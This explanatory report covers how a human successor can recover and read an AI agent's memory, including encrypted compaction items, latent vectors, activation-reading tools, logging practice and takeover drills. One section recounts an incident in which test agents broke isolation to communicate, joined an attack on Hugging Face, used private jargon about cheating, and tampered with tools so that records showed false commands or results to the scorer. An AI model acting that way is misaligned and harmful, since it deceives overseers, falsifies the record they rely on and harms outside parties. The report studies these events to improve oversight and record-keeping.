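The firm's own program may have deleted the readable part. When compaction runs automatically, according to the guide, developers can drop everything before the latest encrypted item to keep requests short. If the developer stored the conversation on OpenAI's servers, the older messages may still be there. According to the forum thread, each stored response points to the one before it, and deleting one cuts the history off at that point, so the successor should export the whole chain before anyone deletes anything from the account.

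OpenAI doesn't state whether the encrypted content is text. The guide calls it a "summary" in passing, while Bolin writes that it preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. A successor shouldn't assume that decrypting it would, or wouldn't, produce readable text.

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, puts more into its encrypted block. According to xAI's *Context Compaction*, a single item replaces the entire conversation, including the system prompt, attached files, earlier reasoning and a shortened record of the messages. The company tells developers that they can safely delete the originals. A firm that follows this advice keeps nothing readable from before the compaction except a few facts about the item, such as the model's name, the time and the number of messages it replaced. In xAI's example, 45 messages totalling 12,000 tokens become a record of 800 tokens.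 The documentation counts the record in tokens but doesn't state whether it is text. For the payments agent, both the ban and the promise would be inside the block.

Each company's item works only with its own service, but may not depend on one particular model. xAI suggests using a smaller model for frequent compactions, which implies that a different xAI model can continue from the result. OpenAI's code samples use the same model before and after compaction, and its guide doesn't guarantee that an item will work with a later model.

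Anthropic's compaction service, OpenClaw and MemGPT all produce summaries in ordinary words, as Codex once did. Those summaries leave things out, but a successor can read them, compare them with the log and give them to another company's model. A successor can do none of this with an encrypted item. Developers in the forum thread complained that they couldn't see how good the compaction was, and that a firm that discards the original conversation is locked in to OpenAI.

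### Reasons for the encryption

OpenAI's stated reason is to support customers who have opted for zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps none of their data. The customer's program stores the encrypted item and sends it with each request. For the model's encrypted reasoning, Bolin explains that OpenAI keeps the customer's decryption key but not the data, and its servers decrypt the reasoning when it arrives. The guide says compaction is also suitable for these customers.

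This explains why the customer holds the item, but not why the customer can't read it. OpenAI could return plain text and still keep no copy. Bolin calls the reasoning messages "proprietary", so OpenAI may also want to keep the model's reasoning private, although neither source gives that as a reason for encrypting compaction items. xAI gives reasons for compaction, such as lower cost and faster replies, but doesn't explain the encryption.

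A zero-retention customer has to be especially careful with its own files, because OpenAI has no copy of the item to return if the customer loses it. If the customer deleted the raw log, the readable history is gone too.

### Cached keys and values

Latent memory, the kind kept as a model's internal numbers, takes several forms. The simplest is a saved copy of something every language model of this type already computes. As the model reads, each of its layers produces two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To produce a new token, the layer computes a third list, the query, and compares it with the key of each earlier token:

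weightᵢ = exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

output = Σᵢ weightᵢ × *v*ᵢ

Here *q* is the query, *k*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are the key and value of token *i*, and *d* is the length of the lists. Suppose the model has read only two tokens, "4471" and "Harlan", and *q* · *k* / √*d* is 2 for the first and 0 for the second. Since exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the weights are 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 and 1/8.39 = 0.12. The output is 0.88 times the value of "4471" plus 0.12 times the value of "Harlan".

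Models normally cache keys and values to avoid recomputing them for each new token. A program can also save the cache and load it later. Activation Beacon, a system covered in Yang and colleagues' survey of efficient agents, compresses the cache. It inserts tokens called beacons into the text, condenses the keys and values of the surrounding tokens into those of the beacons, and discards the originals.

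A person can't use such a file directly. In a model with 32 layers and 1,000 numbers in each key and value, the Harlan entry's 25 or so tokens would take 25 × 32 × 2 × 1,000 = 1.6 million numbers. Another model can't use them either, because it computes queries with different weights, so its queries wouldn't match these keys. But if the firm still has the text the model read, the successor can ignore the cache.

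### Trained memory vectors

Other designs train a model to compress text into a few vectors. AutoCompressor (2023) is an early example, according to *Implicit Graph, Explicit Retrieval* (2026), which calls latent memory in general "largely opaque and difficult to interpret". *ElasticMem* (2026) writes out how a model takes in such vectors:

*X* = [*E*(*x*₁), …, *E*(*x*ₜ), *z*₁, …, *z*_B]

A language model first turns each token *x* into a list of numbers, *E*(*x*). The memory vectors *z*₁ to *z*_B go into the same sequence as the lists for the prompt's tokens. But a memory vector can be any list of numbers and need not equal *E*(*x*) for any token in the vocabulary, so a successor can't look it up to find which word it stands for.

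### Memory pools

MemoryLLM and M+ keep a pool of hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer of the model to the next. In the basic design, described in *MemDefrag* (Yan, Mao and Guo, 2026), the program runs new text through the model and adds the resulting hidden states from every layer to the pool. When the model later answers a question, each layer uses its part of the pool as if it had just read that text. M+ also has a second, larger store in ordinary computer memory and a trained component that fetches states from it.

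The pool has a maximum size, so MemoryLLM and M+ make room by deleting states at random, separately at each layer. If each new note replaces 2% of the pool, about 36% (0.98⁵⁰) of the Harlan entry's states would be left after 50 more notes, with different parts missing at different layers. Deleting a text entry leaves the other entries intact, but here each update removes a little of every old entry, and nothing in the file shows which words are gone.

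The loss is large in tests. On questions about stored Wikipedia passages, MemoryLLM answered 17.4% correctly after 50 updates and M+ answered 17.6%. MemDefrag reached 43.0% by selecting the relevant pieces of the pool for each question and deleting the least informative tokens first. That is still far too unreliable for a list of payments on hold.

### Memory generated during the work

MemGen generates memory vectors while the model is writing, rather than relying on a store of finished ones. A trigger determines when the model needs memory, and small added modules then produce vectors that influence what it writes next. What the agent has learned is in the weights of these modules, and the vectors exist only while the model is running. A successor may therefore find no file for this memory, and copying the disk after the agent stops would save the modules but not the vectors.

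### The claimed gains

Hu and colleagues say latent memory shortens delays and may improve performance, because it can keep detail that a text summary would drop. They also count the absence of exposed plain text as an advantage, but for a successor it is the main problem. *The Latent Space* (2026) goes further and claims "superior fidelity" for memory in continuous vectors.

A direct comparison gives less support for the claim about fidelity. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NextMem*, had a model answer questions from the original passages and from compressed versions of them. NextMem turns up to about 240 tokens into 15 vectors. ICAE, an older design, uses 128 vectors. HotpotQA and SQuAD contain questions about Wikipedia, while LongMemEval, like LoCoMo, tests memory of long conversations. The table shows the share of correct answers:

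| Test | Original text | ICAE vectors | NextMem vectors | Text decoded from NextMem vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 93.5% | 85.7% | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| SQuAD | 93.4% | 77.8% | 32.2% | 75.7% |
| LoCoMo | 69.9% | 54.1% | 28.7% | 54.1% |
| LongMemEval | 69.7% | 49.7% | 19.7% | 54.0% |

The original text did best in every test. The comparison is somewhat unfair to latent memory because the researchers gave the model the right passages, which were short enough to fit in the prompt. Latent memory is meant for histories that don't fit, where the alternative is a text summary that also loses information.

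### Asking the model for a written account

While the model still runs, the simplest way to read any of this state is to load it and ask the model what it contains. For an encrypted item, this is also the only way the providers document. One of OpenAI's code samples compacts a conversation about a trip to Kyoto, then asks the model for the destination city. A developer in the forum thread asked about something that was only in the encrypted item and reported that the answer was "100% accurate". This one anecdote doesn't show how much could be recovered this way after eight months of payments.

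Before asking the agent anything, the successor should turn off its tools so that it can't send a payment while it answers. Narrow questions will probably recover more than asking for a summary, because a new summary can omit the same rules as an old one. For each open invoice, the successor could ask what the agent is waiting for, what it has promised the supplier and what it must not do. Asking the same question several times also helps, because an answer that changes is probably a guess. An answer that stays the same may still be wrong, so the successor should trace it to the log like any other note.

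A model may also be unable to report everything in its latent memory. On LoCoMo, a model answered 28.7% of questions when it used NextMem's vectors directly and 54.1% when a decoder first turned the same vectors back into text.

With a memory pool, the successor can learn from the model's attention as well as its answers. Yan and colleagues stored 20 passages, asked a question, and measured how much attention each passage received. At one middle layer, the relevant passage ranked first in 85.6% of cases and in the top three in 95.7%. If the program recorded when it stored each passage, the successor could ask about Harlan, see which passage received the most attention, and read the firm's email from the day it was stored. This would help even if the model's answer were wrong, but nobody has tested it as a way to recover lost records.

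### Decoders built for the memory

NextMem was the only one of these designs whose developers measured how well they could turn an agent's latent memory back into its original words. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder, which is a language model with a small set of added weights, reads the text and a marker at the end. Its last hidden state becomes the first memory vector.
2. The program adds that vector to the input and runs the encoder again to get the second vector, and so on until there are 15.
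3. A decoder, the same language model with different added weights, reads the 15 vectors and writes out the text.

The researchers first trained the decoder to repeat texts in its input. They then froze it and trained the encoder to replace more and more of each text with vectors, so it had to produce vectors that the frozen decoder could turn back into text.

Reconstruction was much better than for ordinary embeddings. Word-level F1 (out of 1) was 0.96 on LoCoMo and 0.94 on LongMemEval, compared with about 0.70 for ICAE. Storing the vectors with 4 bits per number made almost no difference. But on both tests, answers from the decoded text were about 16 percentage points less accurate than answers from the original. The two experiments selected their texts differently, but the gap may also mean that the few wrong words are often the names and details people ask about.

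Accuracy was also slightly lower on short texts, possibly because the decoder invented words. This matters to a successor because many memory entries are only a sentence long. The successor would need to check a reconstruction of the Harlan entry against invoices and emails, just as they would one recovered from an embedding.

*LatentRAG* (2026) uses a similar method for an agent that searches for information. The agent forms its thoughts and search queries as vectors to save time, but training also requires the model to write those vectors out as sentences, with the stated aim of making the agent's decisions more transparent. In both systems, the developers planned for someone to read the vectors. Most latent memory has no decoder, so a successor would need a more general tool.

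### Activation oracles

Researchers have built such tools, but to find out what a model represents internally and doesn't include in its output. The tools work on activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. One approach, LatentQA, trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained general-purpose models of this kind.

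An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read. The program takes activations from the middle of the original model, puts placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and adds one activation at each placeholder, scaled to fit:

*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| · *v* / |*v*|

In this formula, *v* is the activation to be read, *h* is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, and |*h*| and |*v*| are their lengths. The rest of the prompt is a question in plain words. The oracles were trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activations. Training took 10 hours on one graphics processor for a small model and the equivalent of 90 hours for a large one.

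In the test closest to a successor's problem, a model received a hidden, encoded rule in its prompt and followed it but wouldn't reveal it. The oracle identified the rule in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another test, models gave hints about a secret word, and the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4%.

In a third test, asking open-weight models directly worked better than using an oracle. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods and sports, and then gave each model only a person's name. The oracles answered about 14% of questions correctly for the open-weight models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked directly, the open-weight models answered over 80% correctly. An oracle is most useful with a model that conceals something. A payments agent has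 no obvious reason to conceal why it is holding an invoice, so the successor should ask it directly while it still runs.

The oracles also often give wrong answers without indicating uncertainty, according to Karvonen and colleagues. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that about half of their free-text answers are too general to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots, where a further-trained oracle fails to report a particular concept that may be present in the activations. Even if an oracle reports no rule about Harlan, there could still be one.

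*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) traces part of the problem to the training questions. Many of the answers weren't recoverable from the activations, so training may have rewarded vague replies and guesses. Better questions improved the results on all of the study's tests. The study also tries to prevent "text inversion", in which the oracle works out what text the model was reading and answers from that. Text inversion is a fault in a tool for finding hidden thoughts, but a successor who has lost the text would want it. The tests weren't designed to measure it, so they don't show how often an oracle could recover an invoice number or the word "not".

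### Descriptions of activations

An activation oracle needs a question, and a successor may not know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of models that need none. One model, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training reduces the error

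‖*h* − *AR*(*z*)‖²

where *h* is the activation, *z* is the description and *AR*(*z*) is the reconstruction. The finished pairs captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Always guessing the average activation would score 0%, and perfect reconstruction would score 100%.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had read the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and was about to write a rhyme. The description correctly mentioned a playful poem and an ending with "rabbit", but it misquoted the line as "He grabbed the carrot and ate it quick". To check the part about the rabbit, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, turned both versions back into activations and pushed the model in the direction of the difference. The rhyme changed to match about half the time.

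Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims usually have the right theme but the wrong specifics. A description of a text about a dynasty may name a king the text never mentioned. For the Harlan entry, a description might correctly mention that a supplier's payment is on hold but name the wrong supplier, which matters because a payment run depends on the name. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

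More training doesn't solve this. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that with more training, the descriptions predicted a model's behaviour better but also included more unsupported details. Their method, Flow-NLA, keeps the gains and limits the growth in false details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points to a related difficulty. The verbalizer starts from the same model it reads, so both have learned the same patterns, and a correct description could be a guess based on those patterns rather than something read from the activation.

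There is some evidence that a verbalizer's output reflects the model's internal state and not just the text the model was given. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used three versions of a model, each trained to conceal a different word. When all three received the same text, an unchanged verbalizer produced a different answer for each, which it couldn't have done from the text alone. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also found that a verbalizer works on lightly retrained versions of its model, with a noticeable loss of quality only for the largest one. A successor whose agent ran on a slightly customised open-weight model might therefore be able to use a verbalizer made for the standard version.

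### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues take another approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their tool, the Jacobian lens, needs no second model. It lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, either now or later:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*))

*J* is a table of numbers that records how a small change in an activation at one layer affects the final layer, averaged over 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation *h* by *J* estimates its effect on the final layer. The function norm rescales the result, *W* converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researcher then reads the most probable tokens.

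When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens's list included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens could also show that a model had detected a bug in a piece of code. But Gurnee and colleagues call it imperfect. The standard version finds only concepts that are single tokens, and its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

The more serious limit for a successor is the kind of information the lens shows. Anthropic notes in its summary of the research that models recall simple facts without using the part of their activity that the lens picks out. A list with "invoice", "waiting" and "credit" might suggest that something is on hold, but it probably wouldn't include the number 4471 or show how the words are related.

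The tools differ most in whether anyone has tested them on agent memory:

| Method | Tested on | Results | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, encrypted item | One developer's report | One correct answer | Completeness unknown |
| Asking the model, memory pool | Stored passages | 17% to 43% correct after 50 updates | Older passages wear away |
| NextMem's decoder | Conversations from agent-memory tests | Word F1 of 0.94 to 0.96 | Less accurate answers, possible invented words |
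| Activation oracles | Ordinary activations | 14% to 59% on the tests above | Frequent guesses, vague answers |
| Natural language autoencoders | Ordinary activations | 60% to 80% of variation captured | False names, quotations and details |
| Jacobian lens | Ordinary activations | Words related to what the model is doing | No sentences, few simple facts |

The hidden states in a memory pool resemble the activations that the last three methods apply to, so the methods might work there. Without new training, they are less likely to work on cached keys and values or on trained vectors like NextMem's. A low score on tests with hidden words and invented people also doesn't directly predict the score on a payments record.

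### After the model is gone

All the general tools need the model's weights, the provider's help or a reader that someone trained earlier. To train a reader, such as an oracle or a verbalizer, a developer has to run the original model on many texts and collect its activations. Customers of a commercial service normally can't do this even while the model is available, because the service returns text but not activations. After the provider withdraws the model, they can't run it at all.

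Firms that use latent memory usually run an open-weight model on their own computers, because their program has to save and load the model's internal numbers. The provider can't take that model away. The greater danger is that someone deletes a small file. For example, a successor can't decode NextMem's vectors without the added weights for the decoder, even with the public model. Before anyone updates or clears the machine, the successor should save the exact version of the model, all added weights, the memory files and the program that loads them.

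Encrypted items are mostly a problem for customers of commercial services. If the provider closes the service or the firm's account, the firm still has the encrypted item but can't ask a model about it. The successor could ask the provider for help, but for a zero-retention customer, OpenAI holds only the key, so the firm would have to supply the item. If that fails, the successor can't learn from the item whether the agent ever dealt with Harlan, and has to rely on the user's messages, the sent mail, the bank statement and any raw log.

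## Preparing and testing a takeover by a person

A firm can spare a successor much of this work by preparing while the agent is still running. Most of the preparation means keeping text that programs now throw away, which takes up storage and can conflict with privacy. The firm then has to test whether a person can use what it has kept.

### A log that the notes can cite

Adler and Zehavi (2026) argue in *Storage Is Not Memory* that a memory system can't recover information it discarded before anyone asked for it. Keeping the raw log avoids this loss, but a successor would still have to search months of entries for the source of each line in a summary, unless the summary cites the log.

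Dang, Ichikawa and colleagues presented a method for this in July 2026. According to a blog post about it, *Addressable Recall Compaction*, it works in four steps:

1. The program saves every tool result word for word, with the command that produced it and the step number. It deletes and overwrites nothing during the task.
2. It puts the command and the result through a hash function and uses eight characters of the output as the entry's address.
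3. At compaction, it replaces each long result in the prompt with a stub, which has the address and the first and last lines of the result.
4. When the agent needs the full text, it requests it by address.

When asked to find one planted fact in a long history, the smaller of two models was right 99.0% of the time with this method and 67.2% with ordinary summaries. On difficult questions about long texts, the method raised accuracy only from 25.8% to 27.5%, because most errors there came from reasoning. The tests used only two models and no large coding projects.

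A successor could use the same addresses, but a firm should make two changes. The method stores tool results, but people's messages contain most of the rules and many of the reasons, so they need addresses too. The addresses should also be longer, because if two entries share one, a line about Harlan could lead to an unrelated invoice. Eight characters of this kind allow about 4.3 billion addresses, and the chance that at least two of *n* entries share one is roughly 1 − e^(−*n*²/8.6 billion), which is 1.2% for 10,000 entries and 69% for 100,000.

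*MEMEX(RL)* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses names instead of codes, such as "ctx_units_code_excerpt_002", and adds a short description of each entry. In one example, a 300-token summary and six of these names replace about 5,400 tokens of history, and a person can scan the names like a table of contents. However, the model decides what to store under each name. It can have the program copy a passage exactly, by quoting a few words from the start, middle and end, or it can write the entry itself. If the model writes the entry, a successor who follows the reference finds another summary. It would be safer for the program to copy everything and let the model choose only the name and description.

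The agent's recall command may also stop working when the agent does. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) avoids this by storing the text in ordinary files. Each reference shows the file's path, size and checksum (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file). A successor can open the file with any text editor and use the checksum to confirm that the file is unchanged.

### What a complete log costs

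Not every program keeps a complete log by default. In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on eight frameworks (ready-made programs for building agents) and examined what each left on disk. With the storage settings described in their documentation, six kept an exact record of everything the model received. CrewAI kept its outputs, but without enough structure to rebuild the conversation, and SmolAgents kept nothing.

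The six complete records took up between 0.33 and 5.10 megabytes per task. Much of the difference came from duplicates. LangGraph, which had the largest record, saved the whole history again at every step, so it stored the average piece of content about 13 times. Storing each piece once reduced its record to 0.50 megabytes. Removing duplicates made the stored data 5 to 33 times smaller across the frameworks that kept anything, without losing any of the record.

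If the payments agent handles 100 tasks a day for 170 working days, a complete log would take between 5.6 and 87 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Some tasks leave far more data than others. In a real system for supply-chain quotes, the median task left 0.7 megabytes of data, but one left 131 megabytes.

Keeping raw text can take less computation than refining it into a memory. Cai and colleagues measured how much text the models had to read to turn a conversation of 100,000 tokens into memory entries. The amount ranged from twice the length of the conversation for Mem0 to 21 times for a system called A-Mem.

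### Text and model names beside every vector

In the invented example, the firm's engineers left the text out of the vector database to save space, but this saved almost nothing. An embedding of 1,536 32-bit numbers takes 6,144 bytes, and the 114 characters of the Harlan entry would have added about 2%.

*Mem++* (2026) describes a memory store for organisations that keeps the full text in every record, along with its author, date, embedding and state. The state shows whether the record is still active and which later record, if any, replaced it. Only the state can change, and the program never deletes a record. A successor could check the author field to see whether the ban on emailing Harlan's accounts desk came from the finance director or from the agent.

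These fields don't include the embedding model. A firm should add the model's exact name and version, and note any rounding or noise it applied to the vector, in case some of the text is lost and the successor has to reconstruct it by inversion. The firm can also embed a fixed test sentence with each model it uses and store the result, so that a successor can check a candidate model against it.

### A written account at intervals

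It is easy to ask for a plain-text account while the model is running, but it may be impossible afterwards, so the program should request one on a schedule. If it does so every Friday, the latest account will lack at most a week of work, which the log covers.

The model should write each account from the log, not from the previous account. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested chains of agents that investigated artificial worlds with known rules. Replacing an agent partway did no harm when the new one received the complete record of earlier attempts. But a summary can contain only what its writer had understood by then. For example, the payments agent might see no significance in a March email from Harlan that came from a slightly different address. An account built on earlier accounts would then never include the address, but one written from the log in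 June, after a fraud warning, might.

Tirmazi and colleagues estimated that a long summary of 800,000 tokens would cost $13. At that price, rereading the log for 35 weekly accounts would cost roughly $450. An eight-month log would probably be longer than 800,000 tokens and exceed the context window, in which case the model would have to read it in parts.

The program can write part of the account. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, use a form with fixed fields for handing over coding work. A program fills in the changed files and the latest test command from the logs, and the model fills in other fields, such as what remains uncertain. For payments, the program could copy the list of paid invoices from the bank and the standing rules from a constraint extractor. The model would then write mainly about open questions and reasons, and couldn't overstate what it had paid.

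### Keeping text or deleting it

Anyone who steals a complete log learns everything a successor would, including details about people who never chose to deal with the agent. The payments log could contain employees' expense claims and the home addresses of self-employed suppliers. The EU's data protection law lets organisations keep personal data only for as long as they need it, and in many cases people can demand its deletion. Yu, Gui and colleagues point out that stored logs are useful for recovery and audits but also give a firm more data to manage and delete. A store that never deletes anything, like the one in *Mem++*, would need an exception to that rule to meet such a demand.

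Deleting the text but keeping the vectors is a poor compromise. Since inversion recovered most of the names in short hospital notes, a thief could still identify many of the people, while the successor would have only reconstructions that they couldn't safely act on. If the firm has to delete an entry, it should also delete the vector and any copies in summaries and backups. This is much easier if the log stores each piece of content once.

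There are also ways to delete less, or to do less harm by deleting:

- The firm can keep instructions, promises and open items until the job ends and delete bulky tool results sooner. Someone should check the notes against those results first, because nobody can do so later.
- It can replace a deleted entry with a marker that gives the address, the date and the reason for deletion. The successor then knows that something was there and whom to ask about it.
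- It can store names and bank details in a separate table and use codes for them in the log. A successor with permission can look up a code, and deleting one row removes the details everywhere. The log becomes harder to read, though, and free text may still identify someone.

The right balance depends on the work. Firms usually have to keep invoices for years anyway, so deleting the instructions that explain them would protect few people and could lead to wrong payments. For an agent that answers patients' questions, the text is more sensitive and few entries matter after a case closes, so early deletion makes more sense.

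### Evidence on human readers

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people continue an agent's unfinished work from its memory. The takeover experiments described below use other models as successors. Evidence about people covers only parts of the problem, such as how hard the text is or whether a reader can work out what an agent did.

On the difficulty of the text, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, studied 2,303 instruction files for coding agents, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. They used the Flesch Reading Ease formula:

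score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Higher scores mean easier text. The median score was 42 for Claude Code files and 44 for GitHub Copilot files, both "difficult", and 51 for Codex files, which is "fairly difficult".

The test used a formula instead of human readers, and the formula doesn't measure meaning. "Do not email their accounts desk" (6 words, 8 syllables) scores 88, and "Email their accounts desk" (4 words, 6 syllables) scores 76. Both count as easy to read, although following the second would break the first. The formula was also made for ordinary prose, so commands and file paths probably distort the scores.

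The contents of the files may matter more to a successor. In the part of the study that classified instructions, 75.9% of files covered testing but only 14.8% covered security. Developers tended to make small additions and rarely removed anything, so a successor could find old rules beside new ones. However, these files are for standing instructions, and an agent's notes on its own progress could be easier or harder to read.

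In other studies, people look at records of what an agent did. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people who used AI agents at least weekly reviewed a completed run, either as a chat or as a diagram of its steps. They then did a related task, and those who had seen the chat wrote a new prompt for it. As in a takeover, people read first and acted afterwards. But the agent had already finished its work, so nobody had to find out what was unfinished or which promises were outstanding.

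*Parsing the Stream* (2026) cites work in which people sorted failed agent runs by cause, using an agreed list of categories. Their agreement reached 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. People can therefore read records of agent runs consistently when they have a clear question and a fixed set of answers, which is a reason to use fixed questions in a test. The result doesn't prove that their answers were right, or that someone who knows why a run failed would know how to continue it.

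### How METR's investigators read agent records

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a much larger case. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with agents that should have been isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened.

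Like a successor, they couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. At ten seconds each, the roughly 63,000 ordinary messages alone would take 175 hours to read, which is more than the 144 hours three people would have if they worked eight hours a day for six days.

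The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote over a thousand pages of analysis and used about $400,000 worth of computing. The agents made mistakes that people didn't notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR still believes the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without the agents.

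The messages were hard to understand. The agents wrote them as folder names, in capitals joined by underscores, and gave ordinary words special meanings. An agent was "poisoned" if it had already seen its task's answer in a way that it expected the scoring program to penalize. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. These messages show that agents can develop a private vocabulary within days. The investigators understood them largely by tracing them to the transcripts of the agents that had written and read them, which is good evidence that notes should have addresses linking them to the log. But these agents were writing to one another about cheating on a test, so their language was probably stranger than a payments agent's notes would be.

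The records weren't fully reliable either. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. In about 7% of all transcripts, the agent had tampered with a tool so that the record showed a false command or result. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, meant to fool the scoring program. But a firm can't solve this just by storing the log where the agent can't edit it, because the tampered tool would still send false results to the log.

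### Takeovers by a second model

Testing a takeover with another model is cheaper than using a person, and a firm may be tempted to stop there. KC and Budathoki show why this would be a mistake. They started a coding agent on 75 tasks, interrupted it at set points, such as after its first edit, and froze the files. This gave them 181 unfinished runs. A successor model then received the files alone or with one of three records of the earlier work. The table shows how often each model ended with a correct solution:

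| Successor model | Files only | With raw log | With summary | With structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemma | 42.5% | 49.2% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Devstral | 34.3% | 49.2% | 43.6% | 44.8% |

The models often succeeded with no memory, partly because the code was already correct at 61 of the 181 points and the successor only had to avoid breaking it. At the 110 points where the task was simply unfinished, the models solved between 13.6% and 23.6% from the files alone. A firm that sees a successor finish the job therefore can't conclude that the memory helped unless it has also tried the job without it.

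A model can also make use of records that a person can't. A second model from the same company may be able to continue from an encrypted item, and one trained in a similar way may interpret a vague note as the first model would. All three models did best with the raw log, but the prompts containing it had a median length of 87,000 characters, which would take a person about an hour to read. With the shorter records, Devstral did slightly better with structured notes than with a summary, while Qwen and Gemma did slightly worse. There is no reason to expect people to do best with the same kind of record as any one model.

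A model's failure is also inconclusive, because the model may not know that Harlan's sales manager is the person to call, which anyone in the finance department could have told it. A rehearsal with a second model is still useful. If another company's model, given only the readable notes, can't tell which invoices are on hold, the firm can fix the problem before it takes up a person's time.

### A takeover drill

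To learn whether a person could continue, the firm has to have a person try. No one has published a standard procedure, but the experiments with models suggest one:

1. Stop the agent at a random moment, without warning, and copy everything it has stored. The middle of a task is a harder test than the end of one. In KC and Budathoki's experiment, successors with only the files needed the most steps when the agent had just tried to fix a failed test.
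2. Give the copy to someone who knows the firm but hasn't worked with the agent. Withhold the raw log at first, as well as the agent's model.
3. Ask fixed questions about every part of the task state. For each answer, the person names the entry it came from or states that the memory doesn't contain it.
4. Have them carry out the next steps in a copy of the firm's systems, where no real payment or email can leave.
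5. Score the answers and actions against the raw log and outside records.
6. Give them the raw log and let them correct their answers. The improvement shows how much depends on keeping it.

For the payments agent, the questions could include these:

| Part of task state | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What is the job meant to achieve? | Pay suppliers what the firm owes, on time and only once |
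| Rules | Whom must you not contact, and which payments need approval? | Harlan's accounts desk; payments over 10,000 euros |
| Progress | Which payments went to the bank without a reply? | The list in the log, checked against the bank statement |
| Open items | What is the firm waiting for from Harlan? | A credit note for 1,860 euros |
| Commitments | What has the agent promised Harlan? | Payment within five days of Harlan sending the credit note |
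| Exact identifiers | Which Harlan invoice is on hold? | 4471 |
| Reasons | Why must nobody email the accounts desk? | The director's reason, or "not recorded" |

Someone else should write the correct answers from the log before the drill starts. They should also try the questions on a colleague who hasn't seen the memory, because a question that anyone at the firm can answer doesn't test the memory. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, made a similar check when they built a test of takeovers by models. They tried their tasks without the earlier history and kept only the 739 of 1,130 that needed the history and could be solved with it.

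The test should have the person continue the work as well as answer questions, because finding information and acting on it are different skills. When Li and colleagues gave six models structured notes, Claude Sonnet 5 was best at finding the relevant code, but GPT-5.4 was best at continuing the work. In some tasks, the earlier agent had already changed the address on an order, and the researchers checked whether the new model reported the change and whether it repeated it. The payments drill should similarly include an invoice marked "sent to bank", to see whether the person pays it a second time, and an overdue credit note, to see whom they email.

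An average score would hide the worst mistakes. With structured notes, GPT-5.4 met an average of 92.8% of the requirements per task, but it met all of them in only 52.1% of tasks. The firm should separately count actions that would pay the wrong amount, pay twice or break a ban. It should also distinguish wrong answers from admissions of not knowing, which are less dangerous.

### How many entries to check

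A person in a drill uses only a small part of the memory. The firm can estimate how many of the other entries are wrong by comparing a random sample of them with the log.

Suppose 60 random entries are all correct. If a share *p* of the whole memory is wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct entries is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. For *p* = 5%, this is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so such a clean sample would be unlikely. The usual 95% limit is the value of *p* that makes the chance exactly 5%:

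(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

With 95% confidence, the error rate is therefore no higher than about 5%. In a memory of 4,000 entries, that still allows almost 200 wrong ones. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of entries checked:

| Entries checked, all correct | Highest error rate at 95% confidence | Time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 3 hours |
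| 300 | 1.0% | 15 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 hours |

If one of the 60 is wrong, the limit rises to 7.7%.

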